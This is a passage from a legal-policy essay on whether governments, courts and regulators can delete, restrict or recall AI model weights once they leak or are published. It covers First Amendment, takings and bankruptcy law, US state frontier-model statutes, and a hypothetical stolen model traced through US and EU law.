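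The rule mentions seizing and copying information, but not destroying it. Judges in the malware cases accepted deletion as a form of seizure, but the computers' owners had little reason to object to losing spyware. Someone who wanted to keep a model would have a strong motive to challenge that interpretation.

Officers must make reasonable efforts to give a copy of the warrant, which can be electronic, to the person whose computer they searched. In 2021 the FBI emailed owners whose addresses were public and asked internet providers to contact the rest. In the PlugX operation it notified owners through their internet providers. These owners learned that the FBI had removed something harmful, but a holder who learns that the FBI has deleted a model can restore it from a backup.

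The technical obstacles are greater still. The web shells and PlugX accepted remote commands that the FBI knew how to send, but a weights file doesn't accept commands or contact a server. The FBI could not remotely delete a copy stored offline. To delete one on a connected computer, it would have to find another way into the machine, then locate a file that its holder may have renamed or encrypted.

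### Whether a ban on weights restricts speech

Any American ban on publishing or possessing weights would face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Courts apply strict scrutiny to a law that restricts speech because of what it communicates. The government must show that such a law is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny if the law has another aim and restricts speech only incidentally. The government must then show that the law serves a substantial interest and does not restrict much more speech than necessary. A law that does not affect speech needs only a rational basis.

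Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, brought the best-known case about code in 1995, after the government told him he needed an export licence to publish an encryption program. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled for him, two votes to one. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, and that code does not lose protection merely because it can also direct a machine. It added that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, so the government's argument could expose ordinary speech to the same controls.

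Bernstein's victory is weaker precedent than people often suggest. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the court could decide. The panel had also limited its ruling to source code, which people can read, and expressed no view on object code. But another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, and that decision still stands.

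Courts treated DeCSS, a program for unscrambling DVDs, as both speech and a tool. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), film studios sued a hacker magazine's publisher for posting the program. The appeals court in New York agreed that code can be speech, but stressed that a program can take effect with little human action. The law against breaking copy protection targeted what DeCSS did, not any idea it expressed, so the court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld an order against posting or linking to it. In 2003, California's Supreme Court similarly held that an order to protect a trade secret in DeCSS would not violate the First Amendment if the trade secret was valid.

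The newest ruling concerns New Jersey's gun-file law. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) wrote for a unanimous appeals court that the First Amendment covers some code, but not "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". Defense Distributed's files ranged from ones ready for a printer to plain text about gun laws, and the company had described them too vaguely for the court to tell which kind they were. The trial judge had explained what further information he needed and invited the company to amend its complaint, but it refused and lost.

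Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) argues that this decision improved technology companies' chances of winning protection for code. *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution*, by the gun-control group Everytown Law, presents it as confirming that states may restrict gun files. That overstates the ruling, because the court dismissed the case for lack of facts and did not find that the files were unprotected.

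The Supreme Court may decide whether the First Amendment covers code that communicates something, or only code with further signs of expressiveness. Defense Distributed (2026) raised the question in a petition filed on 10 August, arguing that appeals courts disagree on it (U.S. Supreme Court docket, *Defense Distributed v. Davenport*, 2026).

### Applying the code cases to weights

A developer has three good arguments that weights are protected expression. First, the developer chose how the model should address people and which views it should avoid, so releasing the model may express those choices. Second, researchers publish weights so that others can study how a model works, which is similar to what Bernstein wanted to do. Third, people use models to write, and in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' paper and ink because the government can suppress speech by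 burdening the materials people need to produce it.

The government would reply that nobody reads a weights file to learn what its developer thinks. People typically download weights to make a computer do something, and when a model breaks into a bank's network, that is conduct rather than speech. Even a model's written answers may not be protected. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide.

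The doubt about human authorship also helps the government here, because if no person chose the individual weights, they are less likely to express a person's message. But speech doesn't have to be original to be protected. The First Amendment protects someone who reads out a list of facts or sells another author's book, so weights could be protected speech even if nobody owns them.

A court would probably follow *Corley* and treat weights as a mixture of speech and function. Under the New Jersey ruling, a university that released weights with a paper inviting others to study them could describe an expressive purpose fairly easily. Someone who posted a model stripped of its safeguards and advertised it for hacking would find this harder.

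| Measure | If weights count as expression | If weights are purely functional |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on models that express certain political views | Strict scrutiny; almost certainly invalid | Still likely to fail, because it is aimed at the views in the output |
| Ban on publishing models above a tested level of hacking ability | Probably intermediate scrutiny; may survive with good evidence | Rational basis; probably valid |
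| Requirement to get a licence before publishing any weights | Very hard to justify without strict limits on officials' discretion | Rational basis; probably valid |
| Ban on possessing a dangerous model at home | Uncertain, and harder to justify than a ban on supply | Rational basis; probably valid |

The spread of copies also weakens the government's constitutional case. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government must show that its restriction would actually reduce the harm. A ban passed before the weights were released might do so. If the weights were already on servers in twenty countries, the government would struggle to show that punishing another American for posting them would reduce the harm.

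If weights are speech, American users could also challenge a ban on Chinese models, even though the developers could not. Foreign companies outside the United States have no First Amendment rights, but Americans have a right to receive information from abroad. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the Post Office held back foreign communist propaganda unless the addressee asked for it.

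The Supreme Court has been especially reluctant to let governments punish private possession. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) it held that a state could not punish a man for having obscene films at home, although it could punish people who sold them. It made an exception for child pornography in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), mainly because making it harms real children. In 2002 it struck down a ban on computer-generated images that involved no real child and were not necessarily obscene. An American law modelled on the British offence might survive if it covered only models trained on abuse images or designed to depict real children. If it also covered models designed to create drawings, as the English version does, courts would be much more likely to strike it down.

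European legislators have more room to restrict such models. According to the recitals to the nudification ban, its interference with freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business is proportionate because the ban exempts images made with consent and requires only reasonable safeguards for systems built for other purposes. A European court would weigh those competing interests without first having to decide whether weights are speech.

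### Publishing what somebody else stole

The First Amendment sometimes protects people who publish information that others obtained illegally. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), an unknown person had recorded a mobile phone call between two officials of a Pennsylvania teachers' union, one of whom talked about blowing off school board members' front porches. A local opponent of the union found the tape in his mailbox and gave it to Fred Vopper, a radio host, who broadcast it. Federal law forbade people to disclose a call if they knew, or had reason to know, that it had been intercepted illegally. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that the law could not be applied to Vopper because he had taken no part in the interception and the conversation concerned a public issue.

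A person who reposts leaked weights might rely on *Bartnicki* if they had no part in the theft, but the case would help a journalist more. A newspaper could use leaked weights to show that a company had lied about its model's safety, and it would rarely need to publish the whole model to do so. Two of the six justices in the majority stressed that the ruling was narrow, and the Court expressly left open whether the government could punish people for disclosing trade secrets. California's Supreme Court relied on similar distinctions in the DeCSS case, finding that the technical secret itself was not a matter of public concern.

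A security researcher would have a better claim to publish part of a model, or a method for reproducing a dangerous behaviour, if publication were necessary to prove a public danger. Even then, a court might treat describing the danger differently from giving everyone the means to cause it.

An order that forbids publication in advance, known as a prior restraint, is harder to obtain than a penalty afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In March 1979 a federal judge did stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government abandoned the case that September, after another newspaper printed similar information. A court might well forbid the first release of weights that would help people build weapons, but the government would face the same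 problem as soon as somebody else released them.

### Compensation for destroyed weights

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. A developer ordered to destroy its weights might therefore demand payment for what they were worth.

Such a developer would start with *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency test data to sell its pesticides, and federal law allowed the agency to use some of the data when considering rivals' applications and to disclose some to the public. The Supreme Court held that a trade secret protected by state law is property under the Fifth Amendment. Disclosure destroys the secret's value, which lies in the holder's power to keep it from others.

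Monsanto could claim compensation only for data it submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law promised to keep data confidential if the company marked it as a trade secret. That promise gave Monsanto a reasonable expectation of secrecy. The government had made no such promise before 1972, and after 1978 the law told companies how the agency might use or disclose their data. Monsanto also could not block the disclosure and could only sue for money afterward.

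*Monsanto* concerned disclosure, while a deletion order would keep the weights secret but stop the developer from using them. The developer could argue that this is worse, because a company whose secret becomes public can still use it. It could also cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that the government must pay for personal property it physically takes, in that case farmers' raisins.

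The government would rely on cases about property destroyed to prevent harm. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), Virginia had ordered landowners to cut down red cedar trees because they carried a disease that killed apple trees. The Supreme Court did not require the state to pay for the cedars. In 2018 the federal government classified bump stocks, devices that let a rifle fire very quickly, as machine guns and told owners to destroy them or hand them in. An appeals court rejected a compensation claim in 2021, reasoning that the law had already forbidden people to own new machine guns. The Supreme Court later held that bump stocks are not machine guns, which makes the appeals court's decision an unreliable precedent.

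A deletion order based on evidence that a particular model was dangerous would probably not require compensation, because it would resemble the order to cut down the cedars. The government owes nothing when a court lawfully orders forfeiture or destruction because the developer broke the law. The developer would have a stronger claim to compensation if the government took the weights for its own use or destroyed them merely as a precaution.

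Congress could reduce the risk of having to pay compensation by warning developers in advance. If it passed a statute allowing the government to order the destruction of models above a certain level of ability, anyone who trained one later would find it harder to claim a reasonable expectation of keeping it. But *Horne* limits this argument. The Court described Monsanto's bargain as an exchange for a valuable benefit, a permit to sell dangerous chemicals, and refused to treat selling raisins the same way. A developer would argue that it has agreed to no such exchange because it needs no special permit to train a model.

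The government may owe a developer compensation even if copyright does not protect the weights. Under *Monsanto*, the claim requires property, but a trade secret is enough, so the developer could seek compensation for weights it has kept secret. If it publishes them, it loses the trade secret and this basis for compensation. It would still own its disks, but the government could have the file erased without taking the disks.

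People who downloaded the weights would have even less to claim. They own their computers, and the government might have to pay for a disk it seized and never returned. But they probably have no separate property right in a copy of a file that nobody owns, and a court would struggle to put a significant value on something that others can download for free. A company that had fine-tuned the model and kept its version secret could demand compensation for that version, even though the developer of the original model could not.

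## One leaked model followed through the law

Suppose that a fictional American company called Ternhill sells access to its language model, Tern, in the United States and Europe. Training Tern took more than 10^26 computing operations. Tern is very good at finding flaws in software, and Ternhill's safeguards stop it from helping attackers. Assume also that no court would hold that copyright protects its weights.

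On a Monday, a thief who has copied the weights from Ternhill's servers posts them on a file-sharing network. By Wednesday, strangers have put copies on one hosting site in the United States and another in the EU. Over the next two months, a German firm fine-tunes Tern to test companies' networks for weaknesses and sells access to the fine-tuned model. A US cloud company rents machines to customers who run Tern on them. A hobbyist outside the United States, the EU and Britain keeps a copy on a computer that never goes online.

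| Actor | Who could order what | Ground | Does ownership matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ternhill | The European Commission can request that it reduce Tern's risks, or withdraw or recall the model | EU AI Act | No |
| The thief | A court can order the thief to erase every copy; prosecutors can seek prison and forfeiture | Trade secret law | Not copyright, but Ternhill must have rights in the secret |
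| People sharing the file | A court can order those whom Ternhill identifies to stop | Trade secret law, while the weights are still secret | As for the thief |
| US hosting site | Ternhill can demand removal, but the site can refuse | Copyright takedown notice | Yes, if the uploader objects |
| EU hosting site | Anyone can report the file; a court can order the removal of identical copies | Digital Services Act, plus a law that makes the file illegal | No, unless the illegality depends on Ternhill's rights |
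| German firm | The national authority can order it to correct, withdraw or recall its product | EU AI Act, if the product is dangerous and breaks the rules | No |
| German firm | A court can order it to stop using the weights and destroy them | Trade secret law, if it took them unlawfully | Not copyright, but Ternhill must hold the secret |
| US cloud company and its customers | A court can order them to stop using the weights | Trade secret law, if they knew or should have known of the theft while the weights were secret | As for the thief |
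| Hobbyist | Only local courts or police, if they can find the copy | Local law | Depends on that law |

The trade secret claims depend on timing. Ternhill has a good claim against someone who takes the file on Monday, knowing where it came from. By the time the German firm starts work, the weights may have spread so widely that they are no longer secret. The German authority can still act, but it needs evidence that the firm's product is dangerous. If the firm had built a harmless tool for drafting letters, the theft alone would not give the authority a reason to intervene.

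Other people may have better claims than Ternhill. If Tern has memorised a novel, the novelist could sue the German firm for copying it, even though Ternhill has no copyright in the weights. A data protection regulator could act against the firm if the weights contain personal data.

### Whom the law could force to change Tern

Ternhill can change Tern on its own servers within hours, and the Commission can press it to do so. The change would protect Ternhill's customers but leave the stolen copies unchanged. The German authority can order the German firm to correct its version, and the correction would reach all the firm's customers at once.

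The hosting sites could remove the file, but making them modify it would achieve little, since people who had already downloaded it would keep the original. The cloud company can switch off a customer's machine, but it could not sensibly retrain a model that belongs to the customer's business. An order to modify Tern would therefore have to go to each customer.

Nobody could force a change on the hobbyist's copy of Tern, which will change only if the hobbyist installs a new version. The hobbyist never accepted a licence from Ternhill and has no duties under the EU AI Act. Enforcing an American or German judgment would require help from a court in the hobbyist's country, and someone would first have to learn that the copy existed. The computer is never online, so police could not send it commands. Local police could seize the computer if they found it, but that would not change the model.

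### If Ternhill had published the weights itself

Now suppose there had been no theft and Ternhill had published Tern under the Apache licence. Ternhill would have no trade secret, and it would have given everyone permanent permission to use Tern under whatever copyright it had. The hosting sites, the German firm, the cloud customers and the hobbyist could all rely on that permission. Export controls would mostly stop applying to the weights too.

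The remaining powers belong to parties other than Ternhill. The German authority can still act against a dangerous product, the novelist can sue, and hosts can remove the file under their own rules. The Commission would have a stronger case against Ternhill than it had after the theft, because Ternhill chose to release the weights. In California, the statute reproduced by AGORA treats making a model available for copying as deploying it. A large developer must therefore publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks by the time it releases the weights.

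### If Ternhill has dissolved

If Ternhill runs out of money after the theft and goes into an American bankruptcy liquidation, a trustee takes control of its property and sells it to pay creditors. The trustee could sell Ternhill's disks, its code and any trade secrets that survive. A buyer would pay much less for the weights now that strangers can download them for free.

A regulator can still deal with the trustee for a while. Bankruptcy halts most lawsuits against a company, but American authorities can generally still enforce safety rules against it. To collect money, they must usually file claims alongside other creditors. A trustee can normally abandon property that is worthless or costs too much to keep. But in *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey* (1986), which involved a site holding contaminated waste oil, the Supreme Court held that a trustee may not abandon property in breach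 of a law reasonably designed to protect the public from identified hazards. If a statute required companies to guard dangerous weights, a trustee might have to erase Ternhill's servers or keep them secure. *Midlantic* would not make the trustee responsible for copies that Ternhill never held.

A company can also dissolve without going bankrupt. Under Delaware law, where many large American companies are incorporated, a dissolved company continues to exist for at least three years so that it can settle its affairs and people can sue it. Its shareholders receive whatever is left after it provides for its debts. They may have to return some of that money to pay later claims, but they do not become the developer of Tern. In Britain, any property a dissolved company still has passes to the Crown, which can refuse it. The disks would pass to the Crown, but the weights might not, if they are not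 property.

A company that merges with Ternhill generally takes over its obligations, but one that buys only the weights generally does not. A buyer of the weights would not clearly be Tern's provider under the EU AI Act unless it offered the model under its own name. California's duties fall on whoever trained the model, so they would not obviously pass to that buyer either.

Once Ternhill has been wound up and nobody has taken its place, the Commission has no provider to send a request to. Nobody can send a copyright notice on Ternhill's behalf, and nobody will publish a repaired version. The German authority's powers are unaffected, because it acts against the German firm. The American hosting site and cloud company would face much less pressure, since most of it came from Ternhill's claims.

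Developers could also arrange their companies so that the one answerable for a model has no money. California's legislature addressed this in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed. The bill would have let a court hold all the companies in a group liable if they had purposely and unreasonably arranged their structure to limit liability, and that structure would frustrate recovery. This would have helped against a rich parent company, but not against an independent start-up that had failed.

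### How hard it is to remove a model that has spread

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the official announcement by the House Select Committee on China, dates the start of the inquiry to April. The committees obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool.

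In the report's foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the chairs compare models with telecoms equipment and drones, which people can physically remove. Someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its source. The chairs consider these versions far harder to trace than equipment and write that replacing them "can take months of work".

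That estimate is for businesses willing to replace a model, so it is a poor guide to how long it would take to remove one from people who want to keep it. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports a warning that removing Chinese models later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. The foreword bases this on the history of equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, for which Congress had to fund a $5 billion replacement programme. This is an analogy, and the costs for software could be quite different. A company can often switch models without replacing physical equipment, but it first has to know which model it is using.

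The chairs also want the United States to compete with cheap Chinese models, which gives them a reason to stress the danger of dependence. Other evidence supports their account of how far the models have spread. Graylin and Rosenwasser, who oppose American export controls on models, report that Chinese open-weight models went from less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. OpenRouter passes users' requests to many models, and its customers may not be typical. Singapore's national model and one published by Rio de Janeiro's city government both build on Alibaba's Qwen. An order to delete everything derived from Qwen would affect public bodies as well as start-ups.

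The chairs' main recommendations, as listed by Smalley, include an AI bill of materials (a list of the models inside a product) and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. These could work on businesses like the German firm in the Tern case, because a customer can refuse to buy from a supplier that will not disclose its model, but they would have little effect on a criminal. According to the foreword, an attacker who breached several South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

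### Duties before the weights get out

Since nobody can recall every copy of a leaked model, many proposals focus on the developer while it still has the only copy. The most ambitious American attempt, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), mainly covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The developer would also have had to write down when it would do so and consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

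A full shutdown meant stopping the training, the model and its derivatives, but only those "controlled by a developer". Ternhill would have needed the ability to switch off its own service, but would have had no duty to switch off the German firm's version or the hobbyist's.

Open-model advocates nevertheless saw the shutdown rule as a threat. In Fortune (2024), the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that programmers would hesitate to build on a model if they feared someone might delete it. Marcus replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that the rule did not apply to open models once they had left the developer's control. The text the legislature passed later that month supports him.

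Li had a better argument about the developer's responsibility for misuse, which was that developers could not predict every use of a model. SB 1047 would have forbidden a developer to release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable mass casualties or similar harm. Derivatives included copies outside the developer's control, so a company that published weights would have had to consider what strangers might do with them. The bill asked for reasonable care, not perfect foresight, but a cautious company might still have kept its weights private. Whether that is a fault depends on how dangerous the model is, and the public might want Tern's weights kept private.

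Fortune (2024) reported that other critics found the bill's language too vague. Governor Gavin Newsom objected instead that the bill focused on large models even though smaller ones might be as dangerous, and that it did not take into account whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting (Office of the Governor of California, *SB 1047 Veto Message*, 2024). The letter *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* celebrated the veto and warned that open source had come closer to a major setback than many people realised.

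Three states have since passed narrower laws on frontier models, meaning the most capable ones.

| | California SB 1047 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Vetoed in September 2024 | In force since January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | In force from 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Duty to be able to shut down | Yes, for copies the developer controls | No | No | No |
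| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours | Required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | No | No | For large developers from 2028 |

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the enacted laws as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's law also lets a new office in the state's financial regulator make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Davis Polk explains that the law's heaviest duties fall on large developers, which must publish and follow a framework for assessing their models. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies Illinois as the first state to require independent safety audits. The requirements for those audits and for large developers'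 safety frameworks take effect a year after the rest of the Illinois law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

SB 53 would do little about the theft of Tern. Under SB 1047, Ternhill would have had to report any theft of its weights to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours. SB 53 requires a report only after a death or injury, and by then the file could have been copied widely. Ternhill must publish a description of how it protects unreleased weights. If it does not follow its own framework, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is a small fine for a company able to train a model like Tern. SB 53 gives no state official the power to order a shutdown or recall.

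Montana considered putting a shutdown duty on the user of an AI system instead of its developer. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* describes an early version of a bill that required AI-run critical infrastructure to be able to return to human control within a reasonable time. Legislators removed that duty. The final law, in Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), requires only a risk management policy. The original duty would have suited a downloaded model better than SB 1047's shutdown rule, because a power station can disconnect its own copy even if the developer has disappeared.

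Congress might also override the state laws. A bipartisan House proposal from June 2026 would do so for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*).

China already requires a security assessment before a company offers a generative AI service to the public. Graylin and Rosenwasser count more than 700 models that had completed the required filing by the end of 2025, which weakens the argument that such reviews must stop an industry from growing. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) see the government moving towards a similar review for powerful open weights, under which companies could release basic models freely but the most sensitive ones would stay inside China. Such a review would help other countries only with future models, and only if they and China agreed on which models are dangerous.

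A review before release would not have prevented the theft of Tern, since Ternhill never meant to release the weights. For a closed model, security against burglars and disloyal staff matters more. Prompt reporting of thefts would also give hosts and cloud companies a chance to act in the first few days.

### Duties on hosts and cloud companies

A law could require hosting sites to block exact copies of a model once an authority had identified it as stolen or dangerous. The sites would not have to decide who owned the weights. But a check for exact copies is easy to evade, and a broader filter would block innocent projects, as happened after the Claude Code leak. A fair rule would therefore need a quick way to appeal. The rule would also not cover the file-sharing network, because no company runs it.

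Anyone who wants to run a very large model for many users will find cloud companies harder to avoid. SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify certain customers, keep records for seven years and be able to promptly shut down any machines those customers used to train or run models. These duties would have applied only when a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill. The smallest cluster that met the bill's definition could perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days at full theoretical speed. Running a finished copy of Tern takes far less computing power, so the cloud customers in the example could have escaped these checks.

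Legislators could lower the threshold, but then cloud companies would have to collect information about many more ordinary customers. Cloud companies cannot always see what a customer is running, and inspecting every file would intrude on businesses that store medical records or trade secrets with them. A duty to switch off a particular customer when an authority supplies evidence would be easier to justify than a duty to search. Customers could still move to a foreign cloud company or run a compressed version of the model at home. The duty would probably work best against services like the German firm's, which need reliable machines and paying customers.

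### An authority that does not need an owner

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes a new American agency with its own statutory powers. It would normally review a powerful model for 30 days before release. If a serious threat appeared later, the agency could carry out a 72-hour review and issue a temporary order, followed by a written decision within 30 days. The order would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines.

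Rasser wants the remedy to match the danger. A narrow jailbreak might lead to a repair and monitoring, and a more serious weakness to restricted access. An emergency order would be for acute threats to national security. In June 2026 this would have given the government milder steps to try before its order to Anthropic. The agency would need many more people than the existing federal testing centre, which Rasser says has roughly 30 staff.

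Nearly all of these remedies assume that someone controls the model. Ternhill could limit access to its own service, but it could not add monitoring to the stolen copies. Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer and an advocate of open models, makes a related objection in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*. He argues that export controls work only on something in one place, and that comparable abilities were already available elsewhere. He accepts that a control can gain time, but he wants any power to switch models off to have a published threshold, written reasons, independent checks and a way to contest the decision.

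Those safeguards would matter even more for an authority that could act against downstream copies. Congress could let it send orders to anyone who hosts the weights, sells access to them or rents out machines that run them, whether or not the developer still exists. That would fill the gap Ternhill's dissolution left in the United States. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would partly fill that gap, but its revenue threshold would probably exclude the German firm and most of the cloud customers.

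The authority would have to decide which altered versions an order covered. If the order covered only exact copies, almost any change would be enough to evade it. If it covered everything derived from Tern, it might shut down a fine-tuned version that could no longer attack anything. As a reasonable compromise, the authority could presume that a close derivative is dangerous but let its holder show otherwise in a test. Small companies and universities might need help paying for that test.

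The authority would also need its own copy of Tern to compare with suspected derivatives. Ternhill could supply one while it was in business. If the company was closing down, the authority would have to get one from the trustee before the trustee sold or erased the disks.
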